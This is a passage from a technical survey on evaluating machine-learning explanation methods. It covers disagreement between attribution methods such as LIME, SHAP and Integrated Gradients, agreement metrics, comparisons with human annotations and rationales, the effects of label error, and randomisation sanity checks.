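Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists what they count as disagreement. Twenty-one looked at whether the top features differed, usually the top five to ten. All but one said that the importance values of different methods cannot be compared directly, because LIME reports the coefficients of a linear model while SHAP divides up the model's output. The paper's measures therefore use only the order and signs of the attributions. The simplest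 is feature agreement, the top-k overlap from the first section, here between two explanations A and B:

overlap(A, B, k) = |topₖ(A) ∩ topₖ(B)| / k

Rank agreement is stricter, and counts a feature only if it has the same position in both lists. Spearman's rank correlation compares the whole order. If δᵢ is the difference between feature i's two ranks and there are n features without ties, it is

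r = 1 − 6 Σδᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

These overlap scores are hard to interpret without knowing what random rankings would score. On one data set with seven features, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five (k = 5). Any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three, so the overlap cannot fall below 0.6, and two random rankings would average 0.71. On news sentences they used k = 11, a quarter of the average sentence length, so random rankings would average only 0.25.

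Rank correlation can also exaggerate trivial differences. Take the attributions (0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01) and (0.90, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04). In both, the first feature matters and the others hardly do, yet their Spearman correlation is 0. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) recommends Pearson's correlation because it uses the sizes of the attributions, and here it is 0.998. But one dominant feature can push Pearson's correlation close to 1 even when the explanations disagree about the rest, so a high value doesn't help a user who needs to know the second reason for a decision.

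### The disagreement problem

Krishna and colleagues compared six explainers on four data sets and eight models. The explainers were LIME, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, the plain gradient, KernelSHAP (a sampling-based version of SHAP) and gradient × input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. They either ran the sampling methods until the results settled or used far more samples than usual, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain much of their findings.

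For a network that predicted risk scores for criminal defendants from the COMPAS data set, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants. On news text, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs, though chance would give only about 0.02. On images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. These two figures are not comparable, because LIME and KernelSHAP ranked whole segments of the image and the gradient methods ranked single pixels.

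Practitioners had no good way to resolve such conflicts, which 21 of the 25 interviewed had encountered at work. In a separate online study, participants saw pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and said which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. When they did choose, they often chose the same method, picking KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it. Agreement among people about which method to rely on is no better evidence of accuracy than agreement between explanations.

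### Methods that answer different questions

Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, and each can be correct. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. The gradient ranks the second investment first, since an extra dollar there returns $10 instead of $1.05. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, their contributions are $105,000 and $10,000, so gradient × input ranks the first investment first. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures the return on an extra dollar while gradient × input measures how much each investment contributed to the total.

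The distinction between sensitivity and contribution fits the pattern that Krishna and colleagues found on tabular data. The gradient and SmoothGrad, which both measure sensitivity, agreed strongly on every model. So did gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, which both measure contributions. All four pairs that combined a sensitivity method with a contribution method disagreed strongly. The difference in what the methods measure would produce this pattern even if every explainer worked perfectly.

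Two methods can both measure feature contributions and still disagree. Ancona and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients with occlusion, which sets one feature at a time to zero and records how far the output falls. On an image of a handwritten zero, Integrated Gradients highlighted the empty space in the middle and occlusion did not. They then removed pixels in the order each method ranked them. Occlusion's order changed the output faster at first, but Integrated Gradients' order did better after about 20 pixels. They concluded that occlusion better describes the effect of each feature alone, while Integrated Gradients better describes the effect of many features together.

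The smooth version of the earlier model with a spare feature, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, shows why. At (1, 1), occlusion gives both features 0, which correctly predicts the effect of removing either one alone. Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of (0, 0), gives each feature ½, and the sum correctly predicts the effect of removing both.

Ancona and colleagues call the general property Sensitivity-n. A method has it if, for every set of n features, their attributions add up to the change in output when those features are removed. Occlusion has it for n = 1 by definition, and Integrated Gradients has it when n is the total number of features, because of completeness. They proved that none of the five methods they analysed has it for every n unless the model is linear, in which case all five give the same attributions. In their experiments, occlusion's attributions predicted the change in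 output steadily less accurately as n grew. A conflict between occlusion and Integrated Gradients on a nonlinear model therefore may not indicate a malfunction.

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, later looked for the main source of the conflicts by training networks on simulated data with known feature effects. In their introductory example, one feature averages 2 and adds its own value to the outcome. For a typical case, a method with a baseline of zero attributes about 2 to this feature, while a method with the average as its baseline attributes about 0. The feature can therefore rank first under one baseline and last under the other, even though the two sets of attributions rise and fall together across many cases. When Koenen and Wright measured correlation across 1,000 test cases instead of comparing ranks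 within each case, most methods other than plain gradients agreed closely with one another and with the known effects, provided the data were centred on zero. They conclude that different baselines are the main cause of the disagreement.

That conclusion may not carry over to real data. The simulations had no correlated features and no interactions, while *GRANITE* (2026) defines the disagreement problem by how explanations treat feature dependence and interactions. Its method searches for regions of the data where the explanations agree. The plain gradients also did well on another of Koenen and Wright's tests, a test of only whether a feature mattered at all, so the best method depended on the question even in their simulations.

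*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) makes the same point more generally, showing that eight popular methods all approximate the model near an input and differ only in which neighbourhood they cover and how they measure the misfit. No method is best for every neighbourhood. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* even calls the question of which explanation is correct "usually ill-posed". That view is too lenient when two methods are meant to estimate the same quantity. *Order in the Court* (2021) found an average rank correlation of only 0.28 between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, both of which approximate Shapley values. Either the two used different reference data, at least one was a poor approximation, or the rank correlation magnified small differences.

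Researchers can also raise agreement without improving any explainer. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that explainers agree, and treats the amount of disagreement as a setting that developers can control. This may be useful if the new model is as accurate as the old one, but it changes the model being explained. Ancona and colleagues' methods give the same results on linear models, so agreement may rise only because the model has become closer to linear.

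### One explainer as the reference for another

Some researchers score a new explainer by how closely it matches an established one. A catalogue of metrics from the German research centre DFKI lists many such studies, usually with SHAP or, for images, occlusion as the reference. The bounds on explainer error from the comparison with annotations also apply here, with the established explainer's error replacing the gap between the model and the annotation. The new explainer's error therefore can't be determined from the match when the established explainer's error is unknown.

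Comparing an explanation method with a reference works when the reference is exact. On a small model, a program can compute exact Shapley values by trying every combination of features, and the error of a fast approximation can then be measured against them. Without an exact reference, a low score may only show that the new method differs from existing ones. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) points out that existing methods barely correlate with one another on transformer models, so it makes little sense to demand that a new method correlate with all of them.

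Ju, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) that fidelity tests in effect compare one explanation with another. Deleting a word and recording the change in output is itself an attribution method called leave-one-out. On a classifier of film reviews, they compared it with Marg, a method that averages over likely replacements for the word. Leave-one-out scored higher than Marg (0.541 to 0.477) when the test deleted words, but lower (0.378 to 0.391) when the test replaced them with likely alternatives. A third method, HEDGE, came last in both tests but first in one that Ju and colleagues designed around HEDGE's own way of blanking out words.

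As in the earlier fidelity tests, the choice of alteration favoured the explainer that alters the input in the same way. The test still has more authority than other explainers on what deletion does, because leave-one-out records the model's actual output after a word is deleted and so is exactly right about that effect. But using it to grade an explainer that describes something else is a target mismatch.

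### Reruns and similar inputs

Rerunning an explainer on the same model and input isolates the randomness in the explainer. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, compare a first explanation E₀(x) with m later ones that use new random seeds:

inconsistency = (1/m) Σⱼ ‖E₀(x) − Eⱼ(x)‖₁,

where the double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences over all features. They argue that if the runs differ widely, any single explanation is unlikely to be correct. This is reasonable, although the average of many runs could still be accurate. A low value says much less. The plain gradient involves no randomness, so its inconsistency is always zero, even on the flat function from the first section, where its answer is wrong. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, only MAPLE, an explainer that fits a simple model around each input, often had high inconsistency, so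 the measure did little to separate the other five.

Explanations of similar inputs can differ and all be correct, although Dai and colleagues write that they cannot all be credible. Their measure of instability is the average distance between the explanation of x and the explanations of copies of x with a little random noise added. For min(x₁, x₂), the output depends only on x₁ at (1, 1.01) and only on x₂ at (1.01, 1). An explainer that switches from one variable to the other is right at both points, while one that reports the same variable at both is more stable but wrong at one of them.

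Ju and colleagues tested whether this happens in language models. Earlier researchers had replaced a few words in a sentence with near-synonyms, kept the prediction the same, and found that the attributions changed considerably, so they concluded that Integrated Gradients and LIME are fragile. Ju and colleagues wanted to know whether the model's reasoning had changed instead. They couldn't use an attribution method to check, because the reliability of those methods was in question.

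They therefore built a two-part model that was 85.6% accurate. The first part selects 20% of the words in a film review, and the second classifies the review from those words alone. They then searched for near-synonyms that would change the selected words as much as possible while leaving the prediction unchanged. They measured the overlap between the old and new selections with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and here treats synonyms as the same word. With 10% of the words replaced, the overlap fell to 0.32, and the two selections had no word in common in 31.8% of the reviews. With 20% replaced, the overlap was 0.18, and the selections had no word in common in 50.5% of the reviews.

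The classifier saw different evidence in these cases, so a correct explanation would have to change. The numbers do not measure how often this happens in ordinary use, because the search looked for the worst case and 20% of a short review is only a few words. The two-part model may also be less stable than a standard classifier. Still, the experiment shows that unstable explanations do not by themselves imply a faulty explainer. Keeping the predicted class fixed is a weak control, since with two classes even random reasoning would give the same answer half the time. Ju and colleagues suggest testing explainers on models trained to resist such substitutions and leaving out predictions the model is unsure of.

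An explainer can be highly stable without being accurate. One that returns the same list for every input is perfectly stable. Averaging attributions over nearby inputs also makes them more stable, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that under some conditions this doesn't increase infidelity. But the averaged explanation describes the model's behaviour around the input and may be wrong at the input itself.

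### Similarly accurate models

Many different models can fit the same data about equally well, and researchers call such a group a Rashomon set. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP rankings for pairs of models that made the same prediction. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons across 24 data sets. In one example, a decision-tree-based model and a linear model both rate a defendant as high-risk, but the main reason is prior convictions for the tree-based model and age for the linear one.

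The low correlations came mostly from pairs of models of different types, such as a tree model and a linear model. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times its distance from the average, whatever the other features are. A tree model can learn that education matters more for people with long experience, and its SHAP value for education then depends on experience too. Exact SHAP values depend only on a model's outputs, so two models with identical outputs everywhere would have identical SHAP values. The differences are therefore better evidence that the models differ than that SHAP is wrong, since models can assign the same class labels and still have different outputs. Pairs of the same type trained on the same data had a correlation of 1.000, which suggests that training had produced practically the same model twice.

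Label error can affect this comparison because accuracy is measured against the labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a model that is always right scores 90%, the same as a model that reproduces every labelling mistake and gets another 10% of cases wrong.

If similarly accurate models can work differently, a good explanation should show the difference. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, call this requirement model relativism and show that the usual agreement measures violate it. In their example, one linear model has weights 0.7 and 0.3, and a similar one has weights 0.5 and 0.3. The order and signs of the weights are the same in both models, so top-k overlap, rank agreement, sign agreement and related measures give any explanation the same score for both.

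The hidden difference can change decisions. Suppose the models score two loan applicants, one with features (1, 0) and the other with (0, 2). The first model gives them 0.7 and 0.6, and the second gives them 0.5 and 0.6, so the models rank the applicants in opposite orders. The explanation "both features count in favour, the first more than the second" is true of both models and consistent between them, but a lender could not use it to choose between the models.

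Rawal and colleagues extend the criticism to images. Several models may recognise the same object from different pixels, so scoring explanations against a single "correct" region rewards an explainer for giving the same answer for all of them. Variation alone does not make an explainer good, since one that added random noise for each model would also produce different explanations. Rawal and colleagues require the differences to follow the models' behaviour on real data, but this requirement runs into the problem of correlated features, which also limits their own metric, AXE.

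### When agreement reveals accuracy

Under strong assumptions, agreement alone is enough to work out how accurate explainers are. Suppose three explainers each judge whether a model uses a given feature, and that there is a single right answer. Explainer i is correct with probability pᵢ, which is above one half and is the same whether or not the model uses the feature. Their errors are independent. Two explainers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate of the first two is

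a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Multiplying by 2, subtracting 1 and factorising gives

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

The other two pairs give equations of the same form. Write bᵢⱼ for 2aᵢⱼ − 1. Multiplying b₁₂ by b₁₃ and dividing by b₂₃ cancels the second and third explainers:

(2p₁ − 1)² = b₁₂b₁₃ / b₂₃.

Suppose the agreement rates are a₁₂ = 0.74, a₁₃ = 0.66 and a₂₃ = 0.62. Then the b values are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. So 2p₁ − 1 = 0.8 and p₁ = 0.9. The same steps give p₂ = 0.8 and p₃ = 0.7, and the calculation doesn't require knowing which features the model used.

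Two explainers would not be enough, because an agreement rate of 0.74 fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 but also 1 and 0.74. We must also assume that each accuracy is above one half, because accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would produce the same three agreement rates as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The errors must be symmetric too. Three explainers that call every feature unused always agree, so the formula gives each an accuracy of 1. If the model uses a tenth of the features, their real accuracy is 0.9, even though they have found none of the features it uses.

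Independence is the hardest assumption to defend. Suppose that something misleads all three explainers on 20% of features, such as a striking patch of an image that the model ignores, and that they behave as before on the rest. Their real accuracies fall to 0.72, 0.64 and 0.56. But they agree on every feature that misleads them, so their agreement rates rise to 0.792, 0.728 and 0.696, and the formula gives accuracies of about 0.91, 0.85 and 0.78, which are higher than its estimates without the shared bias.

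A bias shared by only two explainers can reverse the ranking. Ancona and colleagues proved that one version of layer-wise relevance propagation gives the same attributions as gradient × input in any network whose only nonlinearity is ReLU. Suppose a tester enters both as separate explainers, each with an accuracy of 0.7, alongside a third, independent explainer with an accuracy of 0.9. The first two always agree with each other, and each agrees with the third 66% of the time. The formula then gives the pair an accuracy of 1 and the better explainer 0.66. A majority vote would also rank the pair higher, since the two would outvote the third explainer whenever they disagreed with it.

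With three explainers, such failures can go unnoticed, because some set of three accuracies can usually match the three agreement rates. Four explainers give six agreement rates for four unknown accuracies, so some shared biases produce a poor fit. But if all four are equally accurate and share the same bias, every pair agrees equally often and the fit is perfect.

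## What is tested when explanations are compared with human annotations?

Agreement between explainers cannot reveal a mistake they all share. Human annotations, such as a radiologist's outline of a lesion, provide a comparison that is independent of explainers. However, the outline shows what a good model should use, which may differ from what the model being explained uses.

### Boxes, masks and highlighted words

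For images, the reference is usually either a box around an object or a segmentation mask, which marks the object's pixels. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven explainers with radiologists' masks for ten findings. Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from a late layer of an image network, generally performed best. It weights each of the layer's feature maps by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero.

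Saporta and colleagues used two measures. The hit rate, also called the pointing game, is the share of images in which the heatmap's highest pixel lies inside the mask. Intersection over union (IoU) needs a selected region R, which they got by applying a threshold to the heatmap. It divides the area that R shares with the mask A by the area that either of them covers:

IoU(R, A) = |R ∩ A| / |R ∪ A|

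The measures can disagree. One heatmap for fluid around the lungs had an IoU of 0.078 but still counted as a hit. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2023) uses two measures that need no threshold. Mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the mask. Rank accuracy is the share of the top-ranked pixels that fall inside the mask, taking as many pixels as the mask contains.

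For text, people highlight the words or sentences that support the correct answer, and researchers call these highlights rationales. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven datasets with rationales. Precision is the share of the explainer's selected words that people also highlighted, and recall is the share of people's highlighted words that the explainer selected. The F1 score combines them as 2PR/(P + R). A more lenient version counts a whole passage as a match if its intersection over union (IoU) with a human passage exceeds 0.5. When an explainer only ranks the words, *ERASER* varies the cut-off and uses the area under the precision-recall curve.

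All these scores depend on how much the annotators marked. Suppose a mask covers 20 pixels and an explanation selects 5 of them and nothing else. The explanation has a precision of 1 and scores a hit, but its recall and IoU are 0.25. If the model recognises the object from those 5 pixels, the explanation is exactly right despite its low recall and IoU. *Rethinking Explainer Trust* (2025) notes that explanations often cover only part of an object while the mask covers all of it.

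Large masks are also easier to hit by chance. A heatmap with the same value everywhere has a mass accuracy equal to the share of the image the mask covers. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) corrects for this by dividing the share of attribution inside a region by the share of the image the region covers, so a uniform heatmap scores 1.

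### Plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness (how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning) from plausibility (how convincing it is to people). They argue that comparison with human annotations measures plausibility, because the annotations reflect what people think a model should do. They add that an explainer should also work when the model's prediction is wrong, and in those cases the annotators have marked evidence for a different answer.

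When explanations are compared with human annotations, the model's accuracy affects the explainer's score. Suppose an explainer is always right, and the model bases its correct predictions on the annotated evidence and its wrong predictions on something else entirely. The explainer's average score then equals the model's accuracy, so it scores 0.9 on a model that is 90% accurate and 0.7 on one that is 70% accurate. A tester could leave the wrong predictions out of the score, but Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020), in *QUACKIE*, point out that different models would then be tested on different examples.

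DeYoung and colleagues state that agreement with human rationales does not establish what the model relied on, and they report fidelity separately. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) instead combines the two in an overall score, which adds two measures of agreement with human rationales to comprehensiveness and subtracts sufficiency. An explanation with agreement scores of 0.8 and 0.8, comprehensiveness of 0 and sufficiency of 0.6 gets a total of 1. An explanation with agreement scores of 0.2 and 0.2, comprehensiveness of 0.6 and sufficiency of 0 gets the same total, even though it agrees much less with human rationales and is much more faithful to the model.

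An annotation score can measure explainer error only if the tester knows how far the model's evidence departs from the annotation, as the bounds in the first section showed. Rychener and colleagues try to keep that gap small through their choice of task. The model is given a passage and a question from a reading test and only has to decide whether the passage contains the answer. The task itself determines the reference, which is the sentence containing the answer, so no annotator has to judge what counts as evidence. They score only cases in which the model correctly detects an answer. Removing the reference sentence lowered the models' confidence much more than removing all the other sentences, which is evidence that the models used it.

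This is a better reference than a highlight, but it isn't exact. The task determines what a perfect model must respond to, but a real model may also use other sentences. In the original reading test, one sentence was enough to find the answer in 86.4% of cases. In the rest, even a perfect model would need more than the reference contains.

### Training models towards and away from the masks

Baniecki and colleagues tested how much an annotation score depends on the model. They trained a network to recognise findings on chest X-rays, then trained it further on images with radiologists' masks. The extra training minimised

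classification loss + (1/n) Σ ‖E(x) − M(x)‖²,

where E(x) is the heatmap for image x, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, M(x) is the mask and n is the number of images. This rewards the network for heatmaps that match the masks. They trained another version with the masks inverted, which rewards heatmaps that avoid the finding. All three versions used Grad-CAM, and the tests used separate images.

| Finding | Measure | Original | Trained towards masks | Trained away from masks |
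|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly collapsed lung | Hit rate | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| | AUC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Widened central chest | Hit rate | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| | AUC | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Grad-CAM's hit rate ranged from 0 to 0.93 across models that classify about equally well, so a low hit rate on one model is weak evidence against Grad-CAM in general.

Baniecki and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks primarily evaluate the model. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the extra training rewarded the heatmap and not the use of the lesion. Training can increase that reward by making a network rely more on the lesion, but it might also change the network's internal workings so that Grad-CAM draws a different heatmap for the same evidence. Both changes raise the hit rate, but the first reduces model error while the second adds explainer error. Altering the lesion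 in the images and comparing the three networks' responses would have helped to distinguish these changes. The result does support the paper's more cautious statement that the score belongs to the model and explainer together.

The effect was also much smaller in their main experiment, which paired three types of network with four other explainers, with and without pretraining on medical images. In 20 of the 23 combinations with a result, the gap in rank accuracy between the two trained versions was 0.1 or less. The largest gap was 0.24, for a transformer explained with SmoothGrad, and its two versions had almost identical AUCs. Part of the difference may come from the measure, since moving one peak can turn a hit into a miss, whereas rank accuracy depends on many pixels. Baniecki and colleagues also say that the extra training worked poorly for one explainer, layer-wise relevance propagation,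 so its small gaps don't show that it resists manipulation. They trained each model with only one random seed.

The argument was partly a reply to Saporta and colleagues, who had found that Grad-CAM's hit rate was on average 29.4% lower than that of a separate group of radiologists. The comparison included only images that the network had classified correctly. This excluded wrong predictions, but the network may still have made some of the right ones for the wrong reason. The network recognised support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's hit rate for them was only 0.357. Saporta and colleagues warn in their preprint that poor localisation could be due to either the model or the explainer.

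Localisation can also improve without any use of masks in training. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary training of a brain tumour classifier with a method that rewards the network when flipping or cropping an image changes the heatmap in the same way. With this method, the hit rate rose from 27% to 36%, and the share of attribution inside the tumour rose from 11% to 18%. Fidelity showed no clear gain or loss. Insertion improved from 0.73 to 0.78, deletion worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and a third measure stayed at 0.57, but these changes were no larger than the variation between groups of patients. Earlier work had found that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from parts of the image outside the tumour, so a correct heatmap might well highlight those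 parts.

### Wrong labels and wrong outlines

Label error affects these comparisons through both the training data and the reference annotations. Suppose a program labels every X-ray that shows a chest tube as a collapsed lung, even when the lung has re-expanded. A model trained on these labels may learn to look for the tube, and a correct explanation must then highlight it. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) separates two meanings of ground truth, the features responsible for the label and the features that influence the model's prediction, and uses the second to grade explainers.

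An error in the reference has the opposite effect, because it lowers the score of a correct explanation. *Weakly supervised learning and interpretability for endometrial whole slide image diagnosis* compares heatmaps with experts' outlines of cancer on microscope slides of the womb lining. The outlines were coarser than the heatmaps and included some benign tissue. On 129 correctly classified slides, the heatmaps had a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.52. If a fifth of the outlined tissue were benign, that error alone would reduce the recall of a heatmap that marked exactly the malignant cells from 1 to 0.8.

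Radiologists' outlines also vary. In Saporta and colleagues' study, Grad-CAM overlapped with the reference masks 56.1% more than the second group of radiologists did for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. The two groups of radiologists probably disagreed on where consolidation begins and ends.

Errors in the training labels can also go undetected when the reference contains the same errors. Suppose the same people label the X-rays and outline the evidence, and they believe a chest tube indicates a collapsed lung. They outline the tube, the model learns to use it, the explainer highlights it, and the overlap is perfect. Outlines from people who had no part in the labelling would be more likely to expose the problem. When a mismatch appears, correcting the training labels and retraining the model may change the heatmap, whereas correcting the outline changes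 only the score.

### How human rationales fare on fidelity tests

A tester can also treat the human rationale as if an explainer had produced it and measure its fidelity. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) did this in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* for six text datasets and four types of model, from logistic regression to the language model RoBERTa. They used sufficiency and comprehensiveness, counting negative differences as zero and subtracting sufficiency from 1 so that higher scores are better on both.

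Human rationales often scored badly on fidelity. For RoBERTa, the most accurate model, their comprehensiveness was between 0.3 and 0.5. On five of the six datasets, their sufficiency was lower for RoBERTa than for simpler models. An explainer that reproduced the human rationales exactly would get a perfect plausibility score but the same mediocre fidelity scores.

Annotators caused some of the low scores. For a claim about the release date of the album *No Way Out*, they highlighted text that omitted the album's title, and sufficiency was 0.005. In a comment with two personal attacks, they highlighted only one, so the model still detected an attack after the highlighted text was removed, and comprehensiveness was 0.001. Other low scores occurred even though the rationale was reasonable. In one pair of sentences, a man "sits" on a couch and a man is "laying" on it, and a person can see the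 contradiction from those two words alone. Sufficiency was 0.002, which Carton and colleagues attribute to the model's failure to learn that the words contradict each other. The evaluation method may also have contributed, because RoBERTa was trained on full sentences rather than isolated words.

The metric itself caused another failure. When a comment contains no attack, annotators highlight nothing, and a model that answers "no attack" to an empty text then gives the empty rationale almost perfect sufficiency. Carton and colleagues correct for this with

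normalised sufficiency = (S − S₀) / (1 − S₀),

where S is the rationale's sufficiency and S₀ is that of an empty rationale. An empty rationale now gets 0. If S₀ is 0.9, a rationale with a sufficiency of 0.95 gets 0.5.

Carton and colleagues also trained models on only the text that human annotators had highlighted as rationales. On E-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, such a model was more accurate than one that used the full text. But a model trained on the full text lost accuracy when it was given only the rationales. The rationales thus contained good evidence for the task, but the full-text model had learned to use the input differently. Rationales like these can be a poor reference for judging explanations of a particular model.

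### Annotation as measurement

Testers who use annotations need to know how reliable they are. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a model from survey research that divides labelling errors by source. When annotator i labels item j on occasion t, the tendency to give the correct label is

Y*ᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ.

Here μⱼ stands for the item's true label, βⱼ for its difficulty, ρᵢ for the annotator's lasting habits or expertise, and σᵢⱼₜ for passing circumstances such as tiredness. A logistic function turns the total into a probability. For tasks on which reasonable people differ, the model adds a term δᵢⱼ for what annotator i believes is true of item j.

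Chew and colleagues analysed 500 pairs of sentences that four people had labelled according to whether one sentence follows from the other. Two months later the same people judged all the labels again, together with the written reasons for them. When the researchers counted labels that differed from the consensus as errors, the variation was greatest between items (the sentence pairs), with a standard deviation of 0.74, against 0.30 for annotators and 0.22 for occasions. When they counted an error only if annotators later rejected their own answer, the standard deviations were 1.19 for annotators and 0.05 for items.

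Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe these data better than a single shared truth. Their third analysis, of whether people accepted each other's labels, gives only mixed support. Their formal criterion for individual truths requires the variance between labellers, and between pairs of labeller and judge, to be far larger than the variance between items, but these variances were 0.02, 0.23 and 0.94 respectively. The largest variance, 1.16, was between judges, but some people may just be stricter than others. All these estimates are rough because there were only four annotators.

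Applying the model to rationales would require a separate equation for each word or pixel. For word w, it might be

logit P(annotator i marks w in item j on occasion t) = μⱼw + ρᵢ + δᵢⱼw + σᵢⱼₜ,

where logit P is the logarithm of the odds. Now μⱼw is how strongly people in general regard the word as evidence, ρᵢ is a habit of marking a lot or a little, and δᵢⱼw is a lasting preference for certain evidence. Several people would have to mark the same items, and each would have to mark them again later, since otherwise a lasting preference looks the same as a passing lapse. The analysis would also have to compare people who chose the same label, because different answers call for different evidence, and allow for the fact that people highlight phrases and not independent words.

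Annotation instructions also affect which words are marked. In E-SNLI, when the first sentence neither entailed nor contradicted the second, annotators could highlight words only in the second. Many other rationales in ERASER mark enough evidence for the answer but not all of it, so an explainer that finds a different valid passage loses points. DeYoung and colleagues report agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) of 0.62 to 0.85 between annotators for six of their datasets. Because these figures compare marks by different people rather than repeated marks by the same person, they cannot separate lasting preferences from one-off mistakes.

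Even ideal data would not expose a mistake that every annotator makes. The terms μⱼ and βⱼ always occur together for the same item, so if all radiologists outline too much tissue, the data can't separate the excess from the truth. *Position* (2026) recommends building several ground truths for the same problem and comparing the results, so a simpler precaution would be to score the explainers against each annotator separately. If the best explainer changes with the annotator, the ranking depends on whose marks the tester used.

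### When annotations are the right reference

A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool gets the model and the explainer together. If its radiologists cannot work with heatmaps that point to the wrong places, low overlap between the heatmaps and the regions they outlined is reason enough to reject the tool, whether the model or the explainer is at fault. Baniecki and colleagues recommend annotation scores for cases like this, where the goal is to match human expertise. *Explanation Alignment* describes metrics that use the overlap to measure how well a model's reasons agree with people's. For that use, the explainer must be accurate and the annotations correct, so that any mismatch comes from the model.

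High overlap with human annotations is a weaker reason to accept a tool. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users could spot errors with it and make better decisions, but every explanation would misrepresent what the model relied on, so they couldn't use it to find out whether the model uses a shortcut.

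Real heatmaps may not help users to spot errors. Chapagai and colleagues trained two networks on X-rays from the NIH and tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. They measured plausibility by how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the chest. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the findings that one network reported were wrong. Keeping only the half with the highest model confidence lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping only the half with the most plausible heatmaps lowered it to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting by plausibility raised the error rate slightly, from 63.6% to 64.8%. They also calibrated an error detector based on confidence at the NIH. Adding plausibility to it never improved its AUC by more than 0.011.

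The NIH labels were extracted from radiologists' reports by a program, so some findings counted as wrong may be correct, which could hide a real link between plausibility and accuracy. Label error of this kind doesn't explain the Stanford result, where several radiologists had agreed on the labels and plausibility still predicted accuracy no better than chance. But a heatmap can concentrate on the chest and miss the lesion, so the study doesn't show whether closer agreement with a radiologist's outline would be a better warning sign.

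## What do tests that randomise the labels, the model or the explainer rule out?

An explainer that highlights the most striking object in every image can score well against human annotations without describing any model. Researchers can detect this with a null model, a system known to lack the mechanism the explanation is meant to describe. If an explainer draws the same heatmap for a trained X-ray classifier and for a copy with random weights, the heatmap can't be showing what the classifier learned. This test works without annotations of the correct evidence, even if the trained model is inaccurate.

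The triangle inequality shows how much follows from such a match. Let U be the features the trained model uses and R the explanation of it, and let U₀ and R₀ be the same for the null model. Then

d(R,U) + d(R₀,U₀) ≥ d(U,U₀) − d(R,R₀).

If the two explanations are identical, d(R,R₀) is zero, and the explainer's errors on the two models add up to at least d(U,U₀). Identical explanations therefore prove explainer error only if the tester knows that the two models use different features. If the explanations differ by as much as the models do, this lower bound is zero and the errors can have any size.

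### Shuffled labels and random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two randomisation tests for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the label test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it reproduced more than 95% of them. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, so the network can only memorise them and does no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its explanations with those of a network trained on the correct labels, to see whether this extreme label error changed the explanations.

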